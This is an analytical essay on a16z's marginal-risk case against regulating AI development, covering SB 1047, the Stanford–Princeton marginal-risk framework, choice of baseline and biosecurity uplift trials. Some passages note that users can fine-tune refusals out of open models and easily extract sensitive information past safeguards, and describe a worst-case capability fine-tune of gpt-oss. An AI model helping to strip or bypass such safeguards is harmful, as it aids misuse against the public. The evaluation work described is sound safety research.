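# The marginal-risk argument for open AI models as advanced by a16z

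## What a16z argues about open models and new rules

Advocates of the marginal-risk argument hold that artificial intelligence calls for new rules only where it adds to the risks people already face from existing technology, and that lawmakers must understand this added, or marginal, risk before they can regulate it sensibly. Partners at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Californian venture capital firm, have pressed the argument since 2024 in articles, interviews and podcasts. They mainly oppose legislation that would bind the people who build AI models, which they think does particular damage to open models.

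A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer of an open model, also called an open-weight model, publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Meta and the French company Mistral have released models this way. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so people can use the model only through a service the developer controls, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. This control lets the developer watch for abuse, block a customer or withdraw the model, which the developer of an open model can't do with copies on other people's machines.

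Laws can regulate how AI is developed or how it is used. A development rule puts a duty on those who build or release a model, such as testing it before release. A use rule forbids a harmful act, such as fraud, regardless of the tool used. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025), Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, cites computers as a precedent for regulating use. No single law governs how manufacturers build computers, but someone who commits a crime with a computer is responsible for it.

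Two a16z investors have made most of the firm's argument. Martin Casado, a general partner, leads the infrastructure practice and invests in AI systems and the computing they run on. Before becoming an investor, he worked on simulations for the Department of Defense, researched computer networking at Stanford, and cofounded the networking company Nicira, according to *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, an a16z podcast page. Anjney Midha joined in 2023 and was a general partner when he made the statements discussed here. a16z's *Anjney Midha* page now lists him as a venture partner with seats on several boards, including Mistral's. He has also set up his own venture, AMP, to supply AI teams with computing power and capital, as Roof reported in *Andreessen Horowitz General Partner Midha to Establish Compute Firm*.

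### The executive order and SB 1047

Jai Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal and policy officer, traces its alarm to the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023, which is no longer in force. He gave two reasons on a16z's podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated?* (2026), recorded with Casado and Perault. The order singled out models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and he took this as a step towards regulating mathematics itself. It also raised questions about models with open weights, and to him this meant that the government had begun to doubt the value of open-source software.

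A few months later, California took up the compute threshold in state senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The bill drew on concepts from the executive order, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech. It changed repeatedly in 2024, and some of a16z's complaints apply only to earlier versions. As *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024) described the bill in June, developers would have had to certify before training that a model would not provide hazardous capabilities. A new state agency would have overseen developers, who could have been jailed for perjury if they misled it. Amendments in August removed the agency and the perjury clause.

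The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who favoured the bill, quotes much of its near-final text in his *Guide to SB 1047*. That text covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The developer of such a model had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. Before training, the developer needed cybersecurity protections, a written safety plan with a testing procedure, and a way to shut the model down. The developer also had to undergo yearly audits and report safety incidents within 72 hours. If a developer failed in these duties and critical harm resulted, the state attorney general could seek damages and a fine of 10% of the cost of the training computation, rising to 30% for later violations.

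The bill's shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, so publishing a model's weights did not in itself breach the duty. The bill was stricter about modified versions. Anyone who spent more than $10 million adapting a covered model, and also crossed a second compute threshold, became responsible for the result. Below that sum, the original developer remained responsible, even for changes made by strangers.

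California's legislature passed the bill at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. His reasons only partly overlap with a16z's. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) questions cost and computation as measures of danger, but Newsom worried that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and escape the law. He came closer to the firm's view when he objected that the bill ignored whether a system would operate in a high-risk setting, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

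### The premises

Between June 2024 and January 2026 Casado, Midha and their colleagues put the case in varying words and with varying emphasis. It comes down to four premises:

1. Existing law already covers harm that people do with computers, AI included.
2. A new rule works only if it targets a risk that AI adds.
3. Nobody has shown such an added risk.
4. Development rules burden startups and open models most.

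The conclusion is that governments should regulate use, and should leave development alone until somebody shows an added risk.

Premise 1 starts from the claim that AI is software. In June 2024 Casado told Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Safety Regulations*, that he could not see how AI differed from other software, which governments had been regulating for some 70 years. Cars, aircraft and medical devices contain a lot of software and have their own safety rules. Ramaswamy makes the same point about conduct, arguing that a lender who uses a model to discriminate breaks the same law as one who discriminates without it. He accepts that the law may have gaps, and wants legislators to find them and pass statutes that fill them without naming a particular technology. Premise 1 is therefore a presumption, and a specific gap in the law can rebut it.

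Perault complains, on a16z's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, that people hear "regulate use, do not regulate development" and take away only "do not regulate". He has a point, since the firm endorses enforcement against people who do harm with AI. But the examples he gives are violations of existing consumer protection, civil rights and criminal law, and the new legislation the firm would welcome is mostly hypothetical.

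Casado stated the second premise most fully in August 2024 on *SB 1047 passes the CA house*, a podcast by his then colleague Sriram Krishnan and Aarthi Ramamurthy. He told Krishnan that new regulation of software should fit the existing body of regulation and respond to a change in risk that the people writing it understand. In 2026 he argued that without that understanding, nobody can tell whether a rule catches the dangerous cases or makes matters worse. His standard example of a rule that regulates the wrong thing is the compute threshold. He says a developer might spend $1 million training a model on classified information and get something very dangerous, or spend $100 million and get something benign. He also argues that a rule on development has to describe the system it governs, and that any description will leave loopholes because no definition of AI has lasted.

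In a June 2024 Q&A, Midha supported premise 3 by saying that AI may let criminals attack faster and on a larger scale, but that the misuse vectors, such as spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to one victim) and deepfakes, "are the same". Casado told Labenz that someone had telephoned his parents in what seemed to be his voice, said he was in prison, and nearly got $10,000 out of them. He publicly blamed AI until the police, who knew the gang, told him that a person had done the voice. In August 2024, he proposed to Krishnan that the test should be whether AI changes what people can do compared with "software connected to a network". In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024), which Fortune published that December, he cited two fears that had come to little. Many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and deepfakes were supposed to skew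 that year's presidential election.

Midha's remark supports premise 3 only if an added risk has to be a new kind of risk, because faster and larger attacks of a familiar kind still mean more victims. Casado does define marginal risk this way, as a new class of risk that requires a "paradigmatic shift in policy".

The partners also differ over how firm the conclusion is. Midha wants "zero liability at the model layer" without conditions, but Casado attaches some. He told Labenz that deliberately building a model for something illegal is a separate case, and that he would favour controls like those on nuclear weapons if anyone showed that AI contained a mechanism with massive destructive power. In 2026 he repeated that a demonstrated risk absent from today's computer systems would open the conversation about development. The podcast he and Midha recorded between those two statements, a16z's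 *The Current Reality of American AI Policy* (2025), opens with a similar condition: to depart from a posture that the United States developed over 40 years, "we better have a pretty damn good reason". The conditional version is more defensible, and the conclusion above follows it.

The first three premises apply to AI in general. The argument bears on open models in particular because their developers cannot control how the models are used after release. Labenz asked about companies that sell calling agents, AI systems that phone people and hold a conversation, and suggested that such a company should make sure its product refuses plainly criminal requests. Casado thought that "totally fair". A company that runs the service can meet this duty because every request passes through its systems. The developer of an open model can train it to refuse, but users can train the refusals out again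 without the developer knowing. Any rule that holds developers responsible for what happens after release therefore places the greatest burden on those who publish their models' weights.

### Who bears the burden

Premises 1 to 3 concern whether a development rule would do any good, and premise 4 concerns the burden it would impose. The argument depends on premise 4 because if the burden were negligible, a government could adopt such a rule as a precaution and lose little by being wrong.

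Part of a16z's argument is hard to dispute, since an audit costs a small company a larger share of its budget than it costs a large one. Collin McCune, a16z's head of government affairs, says that five people in a garage cannot comply with requirements that suit a company with a thousand compliance staff, and Perault says that many of the startups the firm backs do not even have a general counsel. But not every rule reaches small companies. SB 1047 exempted every model that cost less than $100 million to train, and Zvi points out that below that threshold the bill imposed only some protections for whistleblowers.

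Krishnan put this reply to Casado, who answered that $100 million is not much money in AI. Casado was working with private companies that planned training runs of that size, and he described a startup that had raised $130 million and spent 80% of it, or $104 million, on processors. He admitted that his view was biased. A venture capitalist may call such a company a startup, but it has far more money than the garage startup McCune described.

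Midha objected that nobody knew whether the $100 million included salaries, data or earlier training runs. The near-final text of SB 1047 settled much of this by counting only computation, at average cloud prices. He also thought the dollar threshold shared a flaw with the threshold of 10^26 operations, which small developers would soon cross as computing became cheaper. He was right about the operations threshold. But cheaper computing lowers the cost of training a model of a given size, so that model may fall below the dollar threshold. Because SB 1047 applied only to models above both thresholds, small developers would have come under it only by spending much more.

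Premise 4 is more convincing when the argument is about the large companies. Startups and academics build on open models that firms such as Meta pay to train, and Casado claims that Meta would stop releasing them if it faced liability under an unclear law. Midha compares the bill's treatment of modified models to holding a carmaker liable for every accident caused by a driver who has modified the car. That overstates the final bill, under which a developer would have faced penalties only if its own lack of reasonable care had caused or materially enabled the harm. Still, Meta's lawyers would have had to guess what reasonable care means for a product that anybody can alter, and it seems plausible that some companies in that position would not release their weights. Casado says that Meta had already withheld models from the European Union because of legal ambiguity there. This is his most concrete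 example, though he does not say which legal provision caused the problem.

Casado's evidence from 2026 is thinner. He reported that within the previous two weeks an investor keen on AI had withdrawn a term sheet, the outline of an investment offer, from a startup because of uncertainty about regulation, and that the startup would probably fail as a result. This is a single case, and he named neither the investor nor the startup. It also concerns uncertainty, which Casado calls a bigger problem than any given rule. A settled rule on development might reduce the uncertainty that a hundred competing proposals add to.

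He also estimated that among startups that pitch to him and use open models, about 80% use Chinese ones. He partly blames American regulation, saying that fear of legal trouble keeps the leading US companies from releasing strong open models. But he warns against reducing the matter to regulation, and he also cites the risk of copyright suits under existing law, as well as business strategy. Companies that lead in a technology tend to keep their products proprietary, while runners-up give theirs away to catch up. By that reasoning, American companies would have kept their best models closed even without SB 1047, which never took effect.

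The part of premise 4 that holds up is about open models more than startups. A rule that makes developers responsible for later modifications gives large companies a reason not to publish weights, and smaller companies lose the models they would have built on. Casado's evidence cannot show how strong that reason is compared with the commercial ones.

a16z has money riding on the question, since it invests in companies that development rules would cover or whose suppliers they would cover, and Perault says openly that the firm seeks long-run financial returns for its investors and itself. That is a good reason to want independent figures in place of an estimate from one investor's meetings. It does not settle whether the argument is sound, because the premises are true or false whoever profits from them.

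## Marginal risk as the Stanford and Princeton researchers defined it

In December 2024, Casado urged the United States to focus on marginal risk and wrote that leading AI academics had already proposed the approach. A group based mainly at Stanford and Princeton had developed it over the previous year for a narrower purpose, which was to determine how much danger a developer adds by publishing a model's weights.

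The researchers first raised the question of marginal risk in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Foundation models are large general-purpose models, such as GPT-4 or Llama 2, that other people build applications on. The ten researchers compared open models with closed models and with older technology such as search engines. For many kinds of misuse, they found the evidence of marginal risk "quite limited". They were close to a16z on policy, warning that licensing and liability for downstream harm would burden open developers most and do little to reduce risk.

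Nine of the ten then joined 16 others to write a full paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). It defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk to society from intentional misuse, beyond the risk from closed models or existing technologies such as web search. Several of the new co-authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, so the group was unlikely to be hostile to open models.

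The definition covers only deliberate misuse. In a footnote, the researchers set aside "speculative AI takeover scenarios", in which AI systems themselves escape human control. The paper therefore contains no evidence for or against the risk of a takeover.

### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from threat modelling, which computer security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. The analyst takes one misuse vector at a time and goes through six steps:

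1. Identify the threat. The analyst describes how someone would carry out the misuse and who that person is, because a lone hacker has different methods and resources from a state.
2. Describe the existing risk, meaning the harm of this kind that people already do without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences. These may be technical, like spam filters, or legal, like the laws against distributing child sexual abuse material.
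4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, which is whatever open models add once the analyst has allowed for steps 2 and 3.
5. Judge how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk, either with new defences or by improving the old ones.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve and how quickly attackers will adapt.

The fourth step is to estimate the risk that remains after subtracting what attackers could already do and what existing defences would stop. An open model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia adds little to what an attacker could already find. A phishing email written by a model still has to get past the filters that catch emails written by people. But AI-generated images of child abuse may overwhelm investigators, even where the law already punishes their distribution.

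The fifth step can reduce the marginal risk further, because defenders can also use open models, for example to build better disinformation detectors. The researchers offer no formula, but they still describe marginal risk as an amount, using words such as "low" and "considerable".

### Software flaws and sexual images

The paper works through two examples in full and reaches a different conclusion for each. The first is the automated discovery of software flaws. The people who might misuse it range from individual hackers to states. Attackers begin with an advantage, because they need only one flaw while defenders have to guard against all of them. Attackers also had tools for finding flaws long before language models, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unexpected input until something breaks. Defenders use the same tools to find flaws first, pay outsiders to report them, and layer their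 protections so that a single flaw does not expose the whole system.

Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find software flaws, and it was not clear that closed models were much safer. The researchers showed ChatGPT and the open model Llama 2 the code behind a recently disclosed flaw, and both spotted the error. A company that monitors its closed model would struggle to tell an attacker's request from one by a programmer checking her own work. Language models were also helping defenders. Google engineers had used them to extend a popular fuzzer to more code.

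The researchers judged the marginal risk to be low. In the sixth step, they said this depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and investing in using them, and on more capable models not greatly changing the balance between attack and defence. Their judgment applies to early 2024 and might not hold for better models.

The second example, digitally altered sexual imagery made without the subject's consent, also predates open models. People had used Photoshop to make it for years, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women using simpler face-altering technology. Social media platforms could take such images down, and the nonprofit Stop NCII coordinated removals between them.

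Open image models made the problem worse. Users could adapt a model to produce images of a particular person, and once somebody had shared the adapted model, people with no technical skill could use it. Users could also easily get round any safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues cite several incidents and write of "clear, demonstrated harm". Defence also looked hard, because the models run on an ordinary laptop or even a phone, and safeguards on future models don't affect copies already in circulation. The researchers concluded that open models posed considerable marginal risk.

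This finding bears directly on a16z's premise that nobody has shown an added risk, because the paper reported one ten months before Casado's article in Fortune. But the finding gives little support to a law like SB 1047. Image models take far less computing to train than the largest language models, so Stanford HAI called proposals to license compute-intensive models "mismatched" to this harm. Kapoor and colleagues thought it generally infeasible to stop the spread of image models, and recommended action against people who distribute the images or models tailored to make them. A ban on distributing tailored models would be a development rule, because it binds those who release a model. It would also fit Casado's exception for models deliberately built for something illegal.

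### Seven earlier studies

Kapoor and colleagues also used the six steps to assess earlier research. They chose one study for each of seven misuse vectors that people often associate with open models, and found six of the seven studies incomplete.

Gopal and colleagues' 2023 study of pandemic pathogens is typical. It clearly identified the threat of an untrained person obtaining and making a dangerous virus. But it did not compare what this person could learn from a language model with what they could learn from the internet, or consider how easily users can get round the safeguards on closed models. The one complete study was by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, who examined computer-generated child sexual abuse material in 2023. They first estimated how common it was, then examined what open models added. Photorealistic examples made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they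 studied, and most of the computer-generated material came from the open Stable Diffusion models. They then discussed the possible defences and the weaknesses of each.

The researchers warn against reading "six out of seven" as a finding that six of the seven fears were groundless. They write that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed and may just be insufficient on its own to show that open models increase the risk. They did not limit their selection to studies that compared open models with something else, so some studies fell short of a standard they were not designed to meet. One study per misuse vector is also a small sample of the research.

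Even a complete assessment would not be enough to decide whether a developer should publish a model. The researchers point out that their framework provides no way to weigh marginal risk against the benefits of openness and cannot cover unforeseen dangers.

### An amount or a new class of risk

The researchers define marginal risk as an amount, but Casado reserves the term for "a new class of risk" that requires a paradigm shift in policy. Under his definition, a risk that is larger but not new in kind doesn't count.

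Suppose a gang has $1,000 to spend on fraudulent phone calls, each call costs $10, and one call in 100 succeeds. The gang can make 100 calls and defraud one person. If an AI model cuts the cost of a call to $1 and nothing else changes, the gang can make 1,000 calls and defraud ten people. The nine extra victims are marginal risk as the researchers define it. Under Casado's definition, the model may have added no risk, because telephone fraud is an old kind of crime and the law against it covers all ten cases.

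The researchers examined the condition "if nothing else changes." Kapoor and colleagues reviewed a study by Musser that showed how language models cut the cost of writing propaganda, but they did not accept it as evidence of marginal risk. Running fake accounts and evading moderators probably costs propagandists more than the writing does. The same may hold for the gang. If the script accounts for only $1 of the $10, a model that makes scripts ten times cheaper lowers the cost of a call to $9.10, and the gang can make 109 calls instead of 100. Banks and phone companies may also respond. A cheaper script therefore does not prove that there will be many more victims, though that can't be ruled out merely because the crime is old.

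Casado is asking when lawmakers should depart from decades of existing law, and there is a case for doing so only when a risk is new in kind. A rise in telephone fraud, for example, may call only for more police. But an existing risk can grow enough that a policy that used to work fails, as the example of the overwhelmed investigators suggests. A test for only new kinds of risk would miss this.

The two definitions also lead to different conclusions about sexual imagery. Photoshop could already produce it, so Casado could say that open models have created no new class of risk. The researchers still found considerable marginal risk. The premise that nobody has shown an added risk can therefore hold under his definition, but not under theirs. He cannot support that premise by citing their statements that marginal risk is poorly understood, because those statements are about how much harm AI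 adds.

### What the experts recommended

Casado nevertheless relies on them. He wrote in Fortune that the discussion of AI's marginal risks was still mostly "research questions and hypotheticals", and that "a highly respected collection of organized experts" had said so clearly. He did not name the experts there, but on a16z's podcast in January 2026 he named one, Dawn Song, a computer security researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-author of the 2024 paper. He said she regards the marginal risk of AI as an open research problem. He concluded that, for the time being, "there's no point in regulating the development".

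He seems to have reported her view on the state of knowledge fairly. In her October 2024 talk, *A Sociotechnical Approach to a Safe, Responsible AI Future*, Song (2024) called scientific understanding of AI risks very limited and recommended the marginal-risk framework for studying them. But she also said that risks need mitigating, and that many of those present had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. A year earlier, according to Time, she and other academics had written a paper urging governments to act on extreme risks.

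In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, she and 16 other academics published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). The 17, seven of whom had also worked on the earlier 2024 paper, recommended studying marginal risk across a broad range of harms, from scams to biological weapons. They thought transparency requirements for advanced models would help, and listed what developers might have to report, including test results, a summary of the training data, and incidents such as the theft of a model. They wrote that a registry of capable models "might improve transparency". They also wanted an early warning system as soon as possible, with tests before release and reports of harm afterwards.

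The researchers also proposed a blueprint that would match possible developments, such as a specific dangerous capability, with policy responses. People who disagree about how likely a danger is could still agree in advance on what to do if it appears. The group placed itself between what it described as the two extremes of the debate, "no regulation" and strong regulation against extreme risks.

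Casado's reading has support in the same document. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They added that significant legislation without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. They seem to have had laws like SB 1047 in mind. Their own proposals were tentative. They named no enforcement agency, saw no solid evidence behind the existing compute thresholds, and wanted more study of which developers should have to disclose what. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes Casado's article and the academics' call one after the other as examples of the school of thought it criticizes.

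The 2024 paper also supports Casado's position. Kapoor and colleagues advised governments to fund independent research first and to consider further intervention once somebody had shown a significant marginal risk. Their example of such an intervention was strengthening the defences of likely targets, which places no duty on developers. They also thought that open developers would find it difficult or impossible to meet duties to control downstream use. Casado and these researchers therefore largely agree on liability for what other people do with a model.

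They disagree over disclosure, and the difference became clearer in 2025. In the month he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom had asked three scholars, from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, for advice on how the state should govern AI. The result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, appeared in June 2025. Bommasani was one of its two lead writers, and its senior advisers included Song, Percy Liang and Daniel Ho, who had also co-written the 2024 paper. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) again told policymakers to focus on marginal risk. They asked whether AI presents risks beyond the "previous levels" that society is used to, which is a question about the amount of risk. Like Casado, they judged the evidence inconclusive, but they took this as a reason for policies that would produce more of it.

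They favoured requiring developers to publish information about their safety practices and pre-release tests. The need was clear from developers' scores for disclosure on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. In 2024 the major developers averaged 31% on how they reduce risks and 15% on the effects of their models once in use. The California group also wanted independent evaluation of models, legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and a system for reporting harmful incidents that would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. They endorsed no particular bill. They expected the cost of disclosure to be modest, because companies already produce much of the information internally.

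On other points the California group was closer to a16z's position. They advised against using training compute alone to decide which models a law covers, and thought regulators could deal with some AI harms under existing powers. They also recognised that developers of open models may be unable to track how people use them, and suggested collecting usage data from the companies that host the models for download or run them for customers.

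The two sides draw different lessons from the early internet. Casado cites internet worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, as a new class of risk that led to new policy. On the podcast he said that nobody had proposed to stop work on the internet; people studied what had changed and then made rules. The California group looked at the 1988 worm released by Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, which compromised 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. Researchers had already warned of weak security, but policymakers dealt with incidents one at a time, and by the time the internet became commercial its insecure design was hard to change. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that safety measures should come early. They can't show that earlier rules would have made the internet safer without slowing its growth, but their account weakens Casado's use of the example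 because it shows that waiting had drawbacks too.

Song and Bommasani made the same argument in *Science* that July. Under a subheading that called for policy to "facilitate the generation of" evidence as well as follow it, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, suggested that policymakers treat disagreement among experts as a reason to gather evidence faster. All of this was public when Casado cited Song in January 2026 as support for leaving development alone.

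The fact that marginal risk is not yet known does not justify rejecting all development rules, because some rules require lawmakers to know less than others. Casado's objection that nobody can tell whether a rule catches the dangerous cases is a good one against a rule that forbids or penalises the release of dangerous models. It is much weaker against a duty to publish test results. That duty is also a development rule, but lawmakers can impose it without knowing the marginal risk beforehand, and the reason to impose it is that the risk is unknown.

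Casado could still reply that disclosure is least needed for open models, where he most wants to avoid new rules. Anyone can download and test them, and open developers disclosed more on average than closed ones in the transparency index. This is a reason to ask less of open developers, and perhaps to exempt the small ones. But published weights do not show what data a model was trained on or what its developer found in testing, and they provide no information about the closed models that serve as one of the two baselines.

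## Compared with what: the choice of baseline

Kapoor and colleagues measured marginal risk against closed models or against older technology such as web search. Developers of open models now often use the open models that anyone can already download as the baseline. a16z's premise that nobody has shown an added risk may therefore be true on one baseline and false on another.

The right baseline depends on the decision. A legislator deciding whether AI requires new laws needs to compare it with the tools people had before. A developer choosing between publishing a model's weights and running the model as a service needs to compare an open model with a closed one. Someone assessing the effect of one more release needs to compare the new open model with those already released.

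Casado's 2024 test compares AI with earlier tools, in his words "software connected to a network". This baseline is fixed, so all the risk AI has added so far counts, which makes the test demanding for his own side. His 2026 condition is easier on his side because it requires a risk absent from existing computer systems, which by then included several years' worth of AI models. If the baseline takes in each new model as it appears, an added risk becomes much harder to show.

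### One release, three answers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that criminals using only web search make 200 attempts a year at a serious crime and succeed in 0.5% of them, which gives one harmful event. A developer then publishes an open model. More people now think the crime is feasible, so attempts rise to 300 a year, and 1% succeed, which gives three events. Compared with web search, the marginal risk is two events a year.

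Suppose the developer had instead offered the same model as a closed service and caught some of the abuse. There might have been 250 attempts with a success rate of 0.8%, or two events, so publishing the weights adds one event. If criminals were already using an equally good open model, the three events would have happened anyway, and the new release adds none. The model's marginal risk is therefore two, one or zero events, depending on the baseline.

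Experiments can also miss part of the risk. A study that measures only the success rate per attempt would find that the model doubles it, from 0.5% to 1%. Over the original 200 attempts, that means two events instead of one, and the extra event is half of the marginal risk. The other half comes from the 100 extra attempts, which an ordinary trial cannot measure because the researchers decide how many people take part.

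Risk modellers try to fill this gap with estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk when nobody uses language models, based on historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgment, and then estimates how much their use adds. It notes that the method works differently for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because these have no baseline without AI.

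### People with AI and people with the internet

The most direct test of a16z's premise on its own baseline comes from biology, where researchers have compared people who could use AI with people who had only the internet. The early results favoured the firm. In 2024, RAND, an American research institute, and OpenAI each found no significant gain over internet access. RAND compared 15 teams, and the difference between those with and without a language model could easily have been due to chance, according to a table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). The models tested are now several generations old.

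Developers' results began to change in 2025. The same table lists an Anthropic trial in which people with access to Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as the control group. The finding contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter protections on that model. But Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that developers' trials of this kind were very small, often with eight to ten participants.

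In Zhang and colleagues' own study, by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems at a computer, in some cases for up to 13 hours. Those who could use large language models (LLMs) were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that had expert scores, novices with LLMs did better than experts who had the internet but no LLMs. Almost 90% of the participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite their safeguards.

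Laboratory work gave a different result. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran the largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of the time. Over eight weeks, they attempted a series of tasks that stand in for the work of producing a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

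This is good evidence against the idea that a chatbot in 2025 could turn a novice into a competent virologist, but weaker evidence that AI added nothing. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI tended to get further through the steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with a small handicap or a large benefit.

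The models have also improved. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of the participants' conversations with the models. It found that bad advice from the models accounted for some of the failures that had looked like a lack of manual skill. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a new trial could find more uplift. But it might not, because some participants who got the right advice still failed.

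Averaging the fourfold gain at a computer with the null result in the laboratory would be a mistake. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different designs, and recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately. Uplift in a trial also differs from marginal risk. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the Active Site trial would go with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently expected other obstacles to remain.

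Measured against a16z's own baseline, the premise is only partly right about biology. Researchers have shown that AI greatly improves what novices can do at a computer. Nobody has shown in a large trial that novices with AI complete the laboratory work more often, and no trial measures attacks. Casado could fairly argue that added ability is not the same as added harm. But he cannot cite the 2024 studies as the current state of the evidence, and a finding of "no significant effect" in a trial with nine successes does not rule out an effect.

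### New open models compared with other models

The trials above mostly used closed models, so they test what AI adds to the internet and provide little evidence about what publishing the weights adds. OpenAI studied the effect of publishing the weights before it released its open model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made a version of gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, since a well-funded attacker might do the same. They compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking).

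The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" capability level in its policy. The modified model generally did slightly better in biology than the open models. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but did not substantially advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

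Both comparisons depend on how the researchers set the baseline. They did not modify the Chinese models in the same way as gpt-oss, so they probably overstated the gap between those models and gpt-oss, as they acknowledge. For the comparison with o3, they used a version that does not refuse harmful requests, as an upper limit on what an attacker could get by tricking the closed model. If o3's safeguards stop some attackers in practice, this comparison understates the risk that gpt-oss adds.

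By late 2026, at least one developer was assessing a release mainly against other open models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the company's approach to its first open model as a marginal risk framework, under which a release should add no risk "beyond what is already in the ecosystem". The company rated Beam's effect on biological risk as "Limited", which means no material change relative to comparable open models.

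Beam looks quite different when compared with people. It answered 61% of the questions correctly on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, where a score of 31% already exceeds the median expert's. Beam came first among the 13 open models that Reflection AI tested, but the other 12 also beat the median expert, and four of them scored within about one percentage point of Beam. The same score would therefore concern a legislator who compares Beam with experts but look ordinary to a developer who compares it with rival models.

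Reflection AI also ran a trial with 20 people who had no scientific training. Each had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus, using only the model assigned to them. Ten had Beam and ten had Kimi K3, an open model that was already available. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and one person with Kimi K3 scored 56. The company concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The many zeros give this some support, but nobody in the trial worked with the internet alone, so there is no way to tell what the person who scored 56 would have achieved with a search engine.

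### How small increases add up

Comparing each release with the previous ones can hide a large cumulative rise in risk, which is a well-known weakness of the method. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten developers release open models in turn, and each model adds 10% to the risk that existed just before it. None looks alarming against its own baseline, but after the tenth release the risk is about 2.6 times what it was at the start (1.1¹⁰). The last release alone adds almost 24% of the original risk, because its 10% applies to a larger total. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms for a similar reason, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

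*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* names two possible baselines. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available. Developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which one they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) more directly criticizes the use of marginal risk for open models, calling it a "slippery slope" to make each release depend on a comparison with the last.

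Some developers of open models accept the point. Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the open GLM models, wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026). The framework recommends that developers compare a new open model with existing tools and closed models. It also recommends that they periodically review the cumulative trend, because small increases in risk can compound even when each release looks acceptable.

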